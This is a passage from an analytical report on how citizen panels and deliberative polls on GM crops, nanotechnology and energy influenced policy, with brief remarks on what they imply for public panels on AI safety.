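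Parliament created a gene technology regulator in the Gene Technology Act 2000, the closest match between advice and decision in the five cases. The match is only partial. The panel wanted its new office to deal with ethics as well as health and environmental risk, but Ankeny notes that the law bars the regulator from considering social and economic effects. The proposal might well have succeeded without the panel, since CSIRO (1999), the national research organisation, which favoured the technology, welcomed it in a statement of 12 March.

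Politicians showed other signs of noticing the panel. A committee quoted the panel's conclusions on ethics in the Parliament of Australia's *Human medical research* (1999). State health ministers later accepted GM foods but insisted on broad labelling. *Floodgates opened to GM food*, an article in the left-wing newspaper *Green Left*, reports that they rejected Prime Minister John Howard's proposal to exempt food with less than 1% GM content. This is better evidence of the panel's influence than policy wording that matches its recommendations, but nothing connects the ministers' decision to the panel in particular.

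The conference's best-known effect was on Monsanto, the main commercial backer of GM crops. Its representative treated the event as public relations. He spoke to the citizens as people who needed instruction and reassurance, and they reacted with hostility. By the time the panel delivered its report, he had moved from his reserved seat on the floor of the chamber to the balcony. Goodin and Dryzek write that Monsanto then realised for the first time that it could lose the public relations battle, and had to change its communications strategy. CSIRO also came to see that it needed a dialogue with the public rather than just informing it.

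Goodin and Dryzek take this account from Hendriks's doctoral thesis, *Public deliberation and interest organisations* (2004), which Dryzek supervised, so it rests on one researcher's work. A talk at an Australian agribusiness congress, in agrifood.info's *Gene Technology*, gives it some support. The speaker said that the consensus conference had reinforced lay people's uncertainties and that government and industry had been slow to communicate.

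The claim "for the first time" is hard to believe of Monsanto as a whole, because the company had already run a large newspaper campaign in France in spring 1998, and rival firms complained privately that American companies had misread Europe and inflamed the controversy. It is more plausible for Monsanto's Australian staff. Monsanto did at least appear before the citizens, whereas the beverage industry reportedly went straight to the premier over the New South Wales jury on drink containers. Monsanto changed how it talked about GM crops, but there is no sign that the panel changed which crops it sold.

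### Belgium in 2003

In early 2003 the Belgian minister for consumer protection, public health and the environment, her ministry and the Foundation for Future Generations set up citizen panels in two municipalities, Beernem in Flanders and Gembloux in Wallonia. They asked the panels, which had about twenty members in total, what should count in decisions on growing GM crops for experiments or for sale.

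Both panels wanted the authorities to judge crops one by one and to consider more than the science. The Beernem panel proposed a tax on GM products to support organic farming or pay for damage. The Gembloux panel suggested a fund, financed by companies that test or sell GM organisms, to pay for public research and inspection. *GGO's te velde?* (Stichting voor de Toekomstige Generaties, 2004) prints both panels' advice in full, in Dutch.

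The Beernem members disagreed about field trials. Some wanted Belgium to be no stricter than the EU, so that researchers would not have to go abroad, while others wanted stricter national rules and no trials in their municipality. One person suggested growing and eating GM food on an island with volunteers. The panel recorded these differences without voting on them, so the minister got no clear answer on trials.

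viWTA, a Flemish parliamentary institute, held a separate forum on GM food that May. Its *Nieuwe impulsen voor het debat over genetisch gewijzigd voedsel* (2003) describes how 15 citizens questioned experts in the Flemish Parliament and handed their recommendations to its president. Five advisory councils had earlier stressed the need for a public debate.

The claim that the Belgian government authorised GM crops just before its panels met appears to come from the French case. Participedia makes the claim about the 1998 conference in Paris, in an entry that links to the Belgian panels. Even for France, "just before" is loose, since the decision came five months before the panel's first weekend. The Foundation for Future Generations, a sponsor of the Belgian panels, states that they reported before the authorities had to take new decisions. The Foundation had reason to present its project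 as timely, but the wider record supports it. The EU had approved some GM crops in the 1990s, and these approvals covered Belgium, but it approved no new ones from 1999 until 2004, so Belgian ministers had little to decide in 2003.

That also helps to explain why the panels had so little recorded effect. According to the Foundation, the enthusiasm among the politicians and officials who received the advice was for the method of consulting citizens. Participedia's *Citizens' panels on GMOs* (2020) has "no" under evidence of impact, but it gives no details of any follow-up, so this means only that nobody has recorded an effect.

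### "GM Nation?" in 2003

The British government wanted a public debate before it decided whether to allow commercial growing of genetically modified crops. An independent board ran this debate, called "GM Nation?", in June 2003. The two parts of the debate provide very different evidence.

Anyone could attend the roughly 675 open meetings, so they attracted people who already cared about the subject. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM food, reported that participants at an early meeting worried that too few "ordinary" members of the public had come. Some would have preferred to question experts. The meetings show what worried the people who came, but not how common those worries were among the public.

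The ten "Narrow but Deep" groups were a check on the open meetings, because their members were not self-selected activists. The organisers recruited 77 people, and each group met for two whole days, a fortnight apart. The government said it valued this part of the debate most. But the groups discussed issues that had come up in the open meetings, so the activists still had some influence on the agenda.

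The official report listed five main messages:

- People were generally uneasy about GM.
- The more they engaged with the subject, the harder their attitudes and the more intense their concerns became.
- There was little support for early commercial growing.
- Many people distrusted the government and multinational companies.
- People wanted to know more and wanted further research.

The evidence for the second message, that learning about GM hardens attitudes, has to come from the small groups. People may have come to the open meetings because they already felt strongly, so the strong feelings there cannot show that learning hardened anyone's attitude. In the small groups, researchers could see whether the same people changed their views over a fortnight. Goodin and Dryzek report that clear messages emerged from both the open meetings and the small groups, and that these amounted to a call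 for caution.

The government replied in March 2004 that it took public concern seriously but, having weighed the evidence, would continue to assess each crop individually. It thought existing regulation could deal with most of the concerns. It also promised further action on labelling, on choice for consumers and farmers, and on growing GM and other crops side by side.

That month ministers also agreed in principle to let farmers grow one GM crop commercially, Bayer's herbicide-tolerant fodder maize, subject to conditions. Bayer withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. British farmers did not start growing GM crops commercially in the years that followed.

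One reading is that the government ignored the public. It kept case-by-case assessment, and approved a crop soon after people had told it they did not want growing to start soon. An independent evaluation, quoted by Goodin and Dryzek, found widespread cynicism about whether the debate would affect policy, and concluded that the government's conduct around that time had tended to undermine its credibility. *GM Foods* (Marchant and Askland, 2003) uses the debate to illustrate how hard it is to organise informed and effective participation.

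Goodin and Dryzek agree that the reply changed almost nothing, since case-by-case regulation and the precautionary principle were already official policy. But in their view, the government launched the debate hoping to win support for GM food, failed to get it, and then moved more slowly than it would have without the debate.

The maize decision fits this second reading poorly, because ministers approved a GM crop after the debate and it was the company, not the government, that gave up. The debate may have made ministers attach stricter conditions, but large field trials had also given them a reason to do so. The first results, published in October 2003, showed that growing GM beet and spring oilseed rape was worse for farmland wildlife than growing conventional varieties, while growing GM maize was better. Ministers followed these results when they approved only maize. The promise on labelling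 was not a clear concession to the public either, because Britain had to apply new labelling rules that the EU had adopted in September 2003. The first reading is therefore closer to what ministers decided, although the second is closer to what happened in the fields.

### Retailers, courts and European law

Food companies had begun to reject GM ingredients before four of the five exercises took place. By 1997, according to Marris and Joly, manufacturers and distributors were promising customers not to use GM products even when regulators had authorised them. Carrefour, Europe's largest food retailer, was prepared to offer food without GM ingredients whatever the law required. The large British supermarket chains removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food in 1998 and 1999, four years before "GM Nation?". Ragnar Lofstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, argued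 in *The Independent* that nobody would buy food labelled as GM, and that the government should stop the debate because it would lead to nothing concrete.

Retailers were responding to the same public unease that the panels expressed. The French conference gave some retailers a reason to state their position, but shoppers and campaigners had already pressured them.

In France a court had a more direct effect than the panel. In September 1998 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, suspended permission to grow the Novartis maize after Greenpeace challenged it. The judges thought the application might have lacked the information needed to assess the plant's antibiotic-resistance gene. They were ruling on whether the authorities had followed the correct procedure, so the suspension is not good evidence that the panel changed policy, even though the citizens had objected to such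 genes three months earlier. In 2000 the European Court of Justice held that France had to consent to a crop once the Commission had approved it, unless France had new evidence of risk.

EU law thus limited what any national panel could achieve. A member state could delay a crop but could not easily refuse it on the grounds that its citizens saw no need for it. The most effective step was to change European policy, as France did in June 1999 when it called for a halt to new approvals and in effect got one. France's arguments about labelling and tracing matched the citizens' demands, but also the government's policy from before the conference. The halt led to a trade dispute, in which the World Trade Organization ruled in favour of the United States, Canada and Argentina in 2006 (FoodNavigator, *EFSA hails GM summit despite conflicts of opinion*, 2006).

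The Australian and European panels gave broadly similar advice, as did the Danish panel of 1999, which wanted strict regulation rather than a ban. Yet Australia later licensed GM crops, although several states held back oilseed rape for some years, while farmers in France, Belgium and Britain grew few or none. European approval rules and supermarket policies explain this contrast better than differences in the panels' advice, which were probably too small to account for it.

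Labelling is the one demand that succeeded in both the EU and Australia. The French, Australian and Belgian panels all asked for it, and both jurisdictions introduced broad rules. But the citizens had powerful allies on this point. At the French conference, the food company Danone argued that labelling was the best solution, because it was caught between biotechnology firms that pushed GM ingredients and customers who did not want them.

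## Case studies on nanotechnology and a ranking that steered research funding

After the controversy over GM crops, British scientists and officials wanted the next public debate about a new technology to begin earlier. They chose nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Most of the panels that followed gave general advice that nobody in particular had to act on. In 2008, however, a research funder asked citizens to rank six uses of nanotechnology in healthcare, and then financed work on the two they ranked highest, although its expert advisers may have been leaning towards the same choices. Few other sponsors have had a lay ranking to consult when making a decision.

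### The case for asking early

In 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the risks and ethics of nanotechnology. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation known for its attacks on agricultural biotechnology, was already calling for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. In their 2004 report, the academies recommended a public debate while it could still inform key decisions, "before deeply entrenched or polarised positions appear".

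*Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007) gives the academies' three reasons for thinking there was still time: nobody had settled the technology's direction, its social and ethical effects were uncertain, and the public had not yet made up its mind.

The government agreed and said that well-targeted dialogue would be "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". One aim of its 2005 programme was to establish and maintain public confidence in how the technology developed. Levidow's complaint about the GM panels applies here too, since a government that consults people to secure a technology's future has already decided that the technology should go ahead.

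The US Congress had meanwhile passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003, which called for regular discussions with the public. It named consensus conferences, citizens' panels and educational events as possible formats and left the choice to officials, who could comply by holding a series of public lectures. The provision did not require anyone to reply to a panel.

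Even this was a compromise. According to the blog Technopolis (2004), the House of Representatives had wanted citizens' panels to evaluate the research periodically. Critics objected that earlier attempts at citizen participation had not been effective, an objection the blogger considered mistaken. The Senate reportedly cut the panels, and the final act restored part of the text. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent*, see an unresolved tension in the act between the drive to use the technology quickly and the growing pressure to consider society's concerns. University researchers, not federal officials, organised the best-known American panels on the subject, the National Citizens' Technology Forum of 2008.

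### Nanojury UK and the Nanodialogues

Nanojury UK met in Halifax, West Yorkshire, in June and July 2005. The organisers recruited its 16 members by writing to people on the electoral register and asking youth and community workers for suggestions. The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime in their area, a subject they had chosen themselves. According to Gavelin and colleagues, the jurors then spent ten evenings on nanotechnology and questioned six witnesses. The jury cost £45,000 in cash up to June 2005, and staff put in a good deal of unpaid time.

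The jury was organised by a nanoscience centre at Cambridge University, Greenpeace UK, *The Guardian* and a research centre at Newcastle University. Scientists and campaigners shared responsibility for the evidence, which made it hard for either side to dismiss the result as rigged. The jurors asked for safety tests and more openness about public research money, but none of the four organisers regulated nanoparticles or controlled the national research budget, and those who did had not asked for the jury's advice.

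The Nanodialogues of 2006 and 2007 were meant to come closer to real decisions. Participedia's *Nanodialogues Public Engagement on Nanotechnology (UK)* describes the four exercises, which the government paid for and the think tank Demos ran with partners who could use the results. Two research councils discussed their priorities with a group of full-time mothers and a group of young professionals. In Harare, community representatives and water scientists considered whether nanotechnology could help provide clean water. Unilever brought 28 members of the public together with ten scientists to talk about research in private companies.

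The fourth partner, the Environment Agency for England and Wales, left the fullest record. Some firms wanted to inject iron nanoparticles into polluted soil and groundwater to break down the contamination, and in early 2006 the Agency asked 13 East London residents what they thought. *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology and the environment* (Irving, Bone and colleagues, 2006) reports that the panel met for about 15 hours over three Saturdays and heard 11 experts. The Agency allowed that much time because only 19% of people in a 2004 survey could offer a definition of nanotechnology. The Agency put the cost at £75,000, including staff time.

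The members' discussion soon moved from the particles to the companies and regulators. One said that "it's not nanoparticles we need to govern, it's the people that are making them". They worried that developers rushing to build on the 2012 Olympics site would not wait for long-term tests. All 13 members endorsed a list of 12 recommendations, and in September 2006 the Agency and Defra, the environment ministry, answered each one in writing. The table lists the five most directly related to regulation.

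| What the panel asked for | What the officials answered |
|---|---|
| No nanoparticles in land clean-up until more is known about their long-term effects | Agreed; they had asked industry to hold off |
| A duty on companies to do long-term research | Companies should do it; officials would discuss good practice with them |
| Compulsory publication of test results, good or bad | Yes for research paid for by government; no for companies' own research, which might be commercially confidential |
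| A register of organisations working with nanotechnology (members disagreed on whether to make it compulsory) | A voluntary reporting scheme for two years |
| A group of specialists and lay people to oversee research and regulation | A forum of academics, industry and civil society already existed, with meetings open to the public |

The officials accepted the first request, but the academies had asked for the same thing in 2004. Irving and colleagues conclude that the panel's evidence "adds weight to the existing government position". Participedia states that the Agency changed how it regulated nanoparticles because it listened to the panel. However, the Agency promised only to brief its local technical staff on the risks and to encourage a reporting system so that councils did not approve such a clean-up without weighing them. In Vrydagh and Caluwaerts's terms, this is continuing influence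 with a little enriching.

The officials did not fully accept any of the panel's proposals to compel companies to act. A panel that asked AI developers to publish all their safety tests could expect the same objection about commercial confidentiality.

### Why the advice was so general

In 2005 the British public participation charity Involve convened the Nanotechnology Engagement Group with the government's science office and Cambridge University. The group reviewed six British projects, including Nanojury UK and the Nanodialogues, and found much the same views in all of them. People were excited about medicine and renewable energy, uneasy about the safety of some nanoparticles, and unsure who controlled the technology.

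Gavelin and colleagues drew three recommendations for science policy from these views. The government should give priority to research with wider social benefits, keep looking for risks and base new rules and labelling laws on what it found, and be more open about who funds and regulates the work. A minister could probably agree with all three without having to do anything differently.

Part of the problem was that nanotechnology covers sunscreens, solar cells and cancer drugs, and advice that fits all of them cannot be very specific. Richard Jones, a physicist at Sheffield University who chaired the group, also notes in the Soft Machines article *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology* that a science is harder to explain when it is further from its applications, and that experts disagree more about its effects. Organisers who consult early enough to influence a technology therefore have less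 concrete information to give the panel.

In *Public Dialogue Review*, Doubleday and Teubner (2012) found the same pattern beyond nanotechnology. They examined six dialogues that British research councils commissioned on subjects from stem cells to geoengineering, and identified eight themes that each came up in at least half of them. Participants supported the research conditionally, wanted its benefits and risks shared fairly, and welcomed business as a partner but didn't want it to set the agenda. They also wanted value for money, and regulation that developed alongside the technology.

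Doubleday and Teubner offer two explanations: the organisers had all asked similar questions, and the participants were responding to how Britain governs research in general, which hardly varied between subjects. They advise research councils to start from the eight themes and ask whether a formal dialogue is the right way to deal with them.

If that is right, a government could predict most of what an "AI safety" panel would report, which is another reason to give such a panel a narrower question.

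The review group also found that many institutions had neither the staff nor the interest to use what the panels produced. It recommended that organisers, funders and participants agree on the purpose beforehand, and that institutions reply formally within a reasonable time, explaining what they would and would not act on. The Environment Agency had replied this way in 2006, so readers can see where it agreed and disagreed with its panel.

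### The 2008 ranking

In 2008, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the main British funder of nanotechnology research, was planning a call for proposals on nanotechnology in healthcare. It planned to spend £15 million on the first stage and about the same again on the most promising projects. This was too little to cover the whole field, so the council intended to pick one or two themes.

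The council began in the usual way, by taking advice from a Strategic Advisory Team of about a dozen experts from universities and industry and by consulting researchers, clinicians and drug companies. These consultations produced six possible themes. The council's Societal Issues Panel, which advised it on ethics and public concerns, then backed a proposal to ask the public about the themes as well.

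The research company BMRB ran the dialogue that spring in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea. It recruited 22 people in each city, 88 in all, with a balance of backgrounds, and each group met twice. A steering committee of experts approved the written material. Scientists, social scientists and council staff joined the discussions. According to Jones, many participants valued the staff's presence as a sign that the council took the exercise seriously.

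The participants found something to like in all six themes. But Jones wrote in the Soft Machines article *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (2008) that "a clear rank order emerged" once they had weighed benefits against concerns. He reports which themes came first and second and which caused most concern, but not the exact order of the others.

| Use of nanotechnology | How the citizens saw it | In the call? |
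|---|---|---|
| Prevention and early diagnosis | First: people could use the information to change how they live | Yes |
| Targeted drug delivery | Second: better treatment of serious diseases, with fewer side effects | Yes |
| Surfaces and materials that control pathogens | Lower priority | No |
| Materials for regenerative medicine | Lower priority | No |
| Discovery of new drugs | Lower priority: drug companies seemed the main beneficiaries | No |
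| Devices that both diagnose and treat ("theranostics") | Most misgivings: too much control passes from the patient to the device | No |

The preference for technologies that give people more control over their own health explains both the top and bottom of this list. A test that detects a disease early lets the patient decide what to do about it, whereas an implant that measures a chemical and automatically releases a drug does not. The participants thought that too much caution could make the field stagnate, so they were not cautious about nanotechnology in general.

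The council announced the call in June. In *Special deliveries get smaller*, Corbyn (2008) reported that the council expected to fund eight to ten projects in diagnostics and targeted drug delivery for three years. John Wand, who ran the council's nanotechnology programme, told her that consulting the public "has been very much part of deciding where we go". He also hoped to avoid a repeat of the conflict over GM crops.

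### How much did the ranking decide?

Two months later *Times Higher Education*, a weekly for academics, ran the story under a stronger headline, *Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public*. Corbyn (2008) wrote that the council had declined to fund some research largely because the public objected. Jones told her that scientists had been "really excited" about theranostics, but that it had met "real resistance" in the workshops. He denied that the public alone had decided, and said he knew of no other case in which a consultation had tangibly determined funding.

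The council's nanotechnology manager, Liam Blackwell, objected to the article in a letter, saying that the council was not closing an avenue of study. He wrote that it still accepted proposals in every area of nanotechnology and judged them on their quality, and that choosing themes for one call was not a judgment on the merits of the others. Jones added in the Soft Machines post *What the public think about nanomedicine* that the amount of money had not changed. The magazine's editor replied that the article had made clear that the decision covered only one programme.

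The decision was narrower than the headline suggested. Researchers could still ask the council to fund theranostic devices, but not from this £15 million. It is harder to say whether the citizens were responsible for even this narrow decision.

The match between the ranking and the call doesn't establish that the workshops influenced the choice, because a committee of nanotechnologists might well have picked the same two areas without them. Corbyn's June article described both as "currently buzzing worldwide". An advisory team choosing two of the six themes at random would have matched the citizens' favourites only once in 15 times, but experts don't choose at random. The omission of theranostics is even weaker evidence, since a random draw would have left out any given theme two times in three.

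The best evidence of influence is therefore the testimony of people who saw the decision made. The Strategic Advisory Team made the final recommendation, and Jones, as the council's adviser on nanotechnology, knew what scientists thought of the options. He said that the workshops had given the council something to think about "which was not obvious". If the council's experts had already ranked theranostics last, the citizens' doubts would hardly have surprised them.

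Jones had a stake in the answer, since he had chaired the engagement group and sat on the dialogue's steering committee. Doubleday, who co-wrote both of the reviews discussed above, was also involved in the 2008 dialogue. Much of the evidence on these British panels comes from people who worked on them, and Rayner made the same complaint about public participation in general. The council's letter is biased the other way, because Blackwell was writing to a magazine for academics, some of whom feared for their grants, and had good reason to play down the public's part. Even so, he wrote that the dialogue had "added real value" to the choice of priorities.

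The citizens probably had an inhibiting influence on theranostics and a continuing one on the two themes that won. This would have been much easier to judge if the advisory team had ranked the six themes before the workshops and again afterwards, because anyone could then have compared the two lists. A ministry that asks a panel to rank AI safety measures could easily do the same by writing down its own ranking first and publishing it later.

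In interviews with Doubleday and Teubner, the council's staff said the participants' reasons were more useful than the ranking itself. The ranking showed them only that theranostics should wait, while the reasons also helped them work out what might make such a device acceptable, for example a setting that lets the patient approve each dose. The council passed the participants' hopes and concerns on to applicants and reviewers so that these might influence the projects as well as the choice of themes. Jack Stilgoe, who had run the Nanodialogues at Demos, told Corbyn that the real test would come later, "when we see how different the research projects actually look".

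### Why this panel was easier to follow

The EPSRC's method was typical of the research councils' dialogues, most of which used workshops of about 20 people with experts present. Doubleday and Teubner conclude that the details of the method do not explain which dialogues had an impact. Wherever a dialogue had a positive impact, the relevant decision-makers had taken part in some way. Early planning around a specific decision also helped, as did support from senior managers and staff who knew how to use the results.

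The EPSRC's own consultations had produced the six themes, so the citizens could not choose something the council was unwilling to fund. The council controlled a fixed budget and had to leave out most of the themes whatever anyone said. It therefore had to give up very little to follow the public's ranking, apart from the money and time spent on the workshops, which Jones called expensive and time-consuming. He did not expect the council to consult the public on every funding decision.

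The council also kept the decision for itself. In *The road ahead*, a collection of essays on public dialogue, Stilgoe and Kathy Sykes write that dialogue does not mean the public making decisions instead of policy makers. On this view, the 2008 exercise worked as intended, because the experts heard the citizens and then decided for themselves.

The citizens in 2008 ranked uses of nanotechnology that might deserve research money, not measures to reduce its risks. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a public funder asking a panel which kinds of safety research to support with a fixed budget. Choosing among licensing, incident reporting and a pause in training is a different kind of decision, because a legislature can adopt several or none, and each would impose costs on companies that can lobby against it. By contrast, no drug company lost an existing right when the EPSRC left drug discovery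 out of its call.

The East London panel came closer to ranking safety measures, although its twelve recommendations were in no order of priority. It asked for duties on companies, and those were the requests officials softened or refused. The two cases probably differ more because of what the sponsors stood to lose than because of how well the citizens deliberated.

Ranking can also be too hard for a panel. Doubleday and Teubner point out that lay people are not experts in the trade-offs of dividing limited money between many fields. At a 2010 citizens' forum on environmental change, some members said they found it too challenging to rank types of research on adaptation. AI safety measures could be even harder to rank, because the value of one often depends on another. Incident reports, for example, are much more useful to a regulator that also has the power to inspect the model.

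## Energy decisions in which the panel's sponsor had to act

The sponsors of three energy panels, like the research council behind the 2008 healthcare dialogue, had to make a decision soon after the citizens reported, but much more money was involved. Eight Texas electric utilities asked their customers how to meet future demand, South Korea's government asked whether to finish two reactors, and South Australia's government asked whether to store other countries' nuclear waste. The sponsors had made very different promises beforehand, so the cases offer a rough test of whether a sponsor's commitment matters more than the method of deliberation.

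### Texas, 1996–98

Electric utilities in Texas were regulated monopolies. They had to submit plans for meeting future demand to the state's Public Utility Commission, which required them to take customers' preferences into account. Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) report in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes* that the companies had tried focus groups, which were small and unrepresentative, and open meetings, which mainly attracted people with a lot at stake. Between 1996 and 1998, eight of them instead paid for deliberative polls, in which participants answered the same questions before and after the discussions.

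For each poll, interviewers telephoned between about 850 and 1,500 customers and offered them up to $200 to attend an event lasting up to a weekend. About 200 came each time. A committee that included environmentalists, consumers, shareholders and the oil industry approved the briefing material. Fewer than one in ten of the people the pollsters tried to interview took part, but those who came held similar policy views to those who stayed at home.

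In the first three polls, customers gave each of four ways of meeting demand a priority from 1 to 4. The table shows the average priorities before and after the event, where a higher number means a higher priority.

| Option | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build renewable plants | 2.57 → 2.43 | 2.66 → 2.85 | 2.60 → 2.64 |
| Reduce demand through efficiency | 1.89 → 2.90 | 1.86 → 2.60 | 1.97 → 3.10 |
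| Build fossil fuel plants | 1.81 → 2.60 | 1.69 → 2.12 | 1.67 → 2.06 |
| Import power | 1.53 → 1.67 | 1.50 → 2.27 | 1.33 → 1.89 |

Renewables ranked first in all three cities before the event. Afterward, efficiency ranked above them in two of the cities, and in Corpus Christi fossil fuel plants did too. The scores for renewables hardly moved, and none of the three changes in those scores was statistically significant. The rankings changed because people saw more merit in the alternatives. Luskin and colleagues think the participants had learned that large-scale renewable power would be expensive and perhaps unreliable.

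Yet across all eight polls, the share of participants willing to pay extra for things such as more wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) puts the median for renewables after the events at only $1.50 to $6.50 a month, depending on the utility, and warns that people pay less in practice than they tell pollsters. Still, a utility that had looked only at the rankings might have concluded that its customers were losing interest in wind power, when more of them had become willing to help pay for it.

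The utilities began including renewable energy in their plans and spreading the cost over all customers. Central Power and Light, the Corpus Christi utility, faced a challenge over a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills. It went back to its poll participants more than a year after the poll, and they found the plan acceptable and suggested that the company might do more. In 1999 the state legislature opened the retail electricity market to competition, and in the same act required retailers to get about 3% of their supply from renewable sources by 2009.

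Luskin and colleagues write that companies invested in West Texas wind "directly and consciously as a direct result" of the polls. The conference paper *What Texans want from their electric utility* says that the utilities' discovery of what customers wanted, "more than any other factor", led to nearly $200 million of renewable projects due for completion by summer 1999. *Cheap and Clean*, a book review in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says that after the meetings the eight companies chose wind for their next 1,000 megawatts of capacity.

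Lehr and colleagues, more cautiously, believe the polls made both utilities and regulators more committed to renewables, but call it "disingenuous" to give the polls sole credit for the changes in law and regulation. Texas also had excellent wind sites, the technology was improving, and bids for new renewable projects were already competitive with fossil fuel plants. Even this account comes from insiders, since two of its authors, Will Guild and Dennis Thomas, had helped to stage the polls. Luskin and Fishkin also had an interest, because their research centre received fees from the Deliberative Polling trademark.

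The claim about the early projects is plausible, because the utilities planned them before any law required renewable energy. But the 1,000 megawatts included projects built by independent developers as well as utilities, and more than 900 megawatts of wind capacity started up in 2001, after the legislature had acted. The polls could have contributed to most of that capacity only by influencing the law or companies' expectations of it.

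Politicians had other reasons to favour the law. According to The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013), a book excerpt, Governor George W. Bush was already pressing state agencies to pay attention to renewable energy in spring 1996, before the first poll. The best evidence that the polls changed an official's mind comes from Pat Wood, the chairman of the Commission, who sat on the expert panel in Corpus Christi. Wood later said that he "was not Mr. Tree Hugger" in his early days at the Commission, but that travelling the state and studying in-depth surveys had convinced him that many consumers wanted renewable energy.

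The utilities had to consult their customers and file the results with a regulator that could reject their plans, though they had not promised to do what customers preferred. Neither the utilities nor the regulator expected the results, but the utilities could accept them because customers would pay for the wind farms.

### South Korea, 2017

Moon Jae-in won the South Korean presidency in 2017 after promising to scrap Shin-Kori 5 and 6, two reactors under construction near Ulsan. By then, according to Nuclear Engineering International, the work was 29.5% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). There was an outcry when construction stopped, and the government decided to let a panel of citizens choose whether to scrap the reactors. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, stress that the government promised to follow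 the result, not just take it into account. None of the sponsors of the GM and nanotechnology panels had made that promise.

This was also a deliberative poll, but a much longer one. A committee of nine surveyed about 20,000 people and found 5,981 willing to take part. It drew 500 of them, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. Preparation and debate took 33 days, according to Participedia. The members received 11 video lectures and a 70-page book containing a chapter from each side, in reverse order in half the copies. They then spent three days together in October.

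In the final survey, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors and 40.5% to abandon them. The number of undecided members fell from about 130 before the three-day meeting to about 13 afterwards. On wider policy, 53.2% wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power.

The panel also rated the considerations behind its choice on a scale from 1 to 7. Safety came first with 6.7, ahead of a stable energy supply with 6.33 and the environment with 6.29. This ranking predicted the vote poorly. Kim and colleagues found that members were more likely to want the reactors finished if they attached less importance to safety and the environment, or more to cost and a stable supply. Almost everyone thought safety mattered, so the average could not show how members would weigh it against the other considerations. A panel on AI could likewise rank safety first and then vote against a pause in training.

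Moon accepted the committee's recommendation two days after it was announced. In a statement quoted in World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*, he asked supporters of his pledge to accept it too. Work on the two reactors would resume, but the government would not allow construction of any others.

This is the clearest case so far of a sponsor abandoning a published plan after a panel disagreed with it. Still, the result was only a partial defeat for Moon. The outcry had already made the pledge hard to keep, much as the petition in Leicester had weakened the health authority's plan, and the panel gave him a respectable way to drop it. The vote on wider policy also supported his programme to phase out nuclear power.

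Some commentators had suspected the government of stopping construction first to push the panel towards a "no", but the panel did not reach that verdict. Members complained that an hour was too short for groups of nine or ten, particularly as each group had to spend part of it agreeing on questions for the experts. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that the process took too little account of people living near the plant.

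The decision to resume construction was hard to reverse once builders were back on the site, but the ban on further reactors did not last. World Nuclear News' *Site work for Shin Hanul 3 and 4 set to start* reports that the government later approved the plan for two more reactors.

### South Australia, 2016

In May 2016 a royal commission recommended that South Australia consider permanently storing high-level nuclear waste from abroad, a business no other place had entered. The commission estimated that this could bring in $100 billion more than it cost. Green puts the amount of high-level waste at 138,000 tonnes in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, a critical article in the newsletter *Nuclear Monitor*.

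The state's premier, Jay Weatherill, said that a jury would "clarify the choices the Government will make" but that the decision was "a matter for Government", according to InDaily's *Citizens’ Juries to decide nuclear future* (2016). He also said he couldn't see the plan succeeding if one of the main parties opposed it.

A first jury of about 50 people chose the subjects for a statewide consultation. A second jury of 328 then met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses. Its task was to decide under what circumstances, if any, the state could pursue nuclear waste disposal. On 6 November, two-thirds of the jurors said they did not want it "under any circumstances", while a third would go ahead on conditions. World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* lists their main reasons as too little information, no consent from Aboriginal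 people and an unconvincing economic case. Many jurors also doubted that the government could build and run a disposal site.

The jury did not run smoothly. Carson (2017) reviewed it in *Learnings from South Australia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury*, written for newDemocracy, which had designed the process. Some jurors put red dots on their name tags to signal "no", and the organisers noted about 30 comments from others who felt intimidated. Carson also blames the government for promoting the plan so openly that incoming jurors suspected the outcome was fixed. In her view, the consultation needed two years, but the government had allowed six months.

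These problems matter because the jury was far more hostile to the plan than the public. In a representative survey of 4,000 South Australians, 43% supported pursuing a waste facility and 37% opposed it. Jurors may have turned against the plan because of the evidence they heard, or because of pressure from the group with the red dots. That group probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since only about 5% of jurors held strong views at recruitment, roughly the same share as in the wider community.

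Liberal opposition leader Steven Marshall withdrew his party's support in the week after the verdict. In his reply, recorded in South Australian Hansard's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), Weatherill considered the survey alongside the jury's report and proposed to leave the matter to a future referendum. He would not change the law for now. If the plan ever went ahead, the local Aboriginal community would have a final veto, a concession he linked to the weight non-Aboriginal jurors had given to Aboriginal views. newDemocracy's founder was unimpressed and thought the government should not ignore the jury, according to InDaily's *Citizens’ jury designer says Govt has “stopped listening”* (2016).

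By June 2017 Weatherill was calling the project "dead". InDaily's *There’s no foreseeable opportunity for this* (2017) reports that he blamed the lack of bipartisan support and didn't expect the idea to return for a very long time. WISE's *How South Australians dumped nuclear dump* quotes the head of the lobby group Business SA as saying "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead" months earlier.

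The jury therefore probably helped to stop the plan, but mainly by making it easy for the opposition Liberals to reject it. They might have done so anyway, since a state election was due in 2018 and members of Weatherill's own party also opposed the idea.

### Comparing the sponsors' commitments

| | Texas | South Korea | South Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior commitment | Legal duty to consult and report to a regulator | Promise to follow the result | Promise to consider the result |
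| Time spent together | One weekend or less | Three days, after a month of preparation | Six days |
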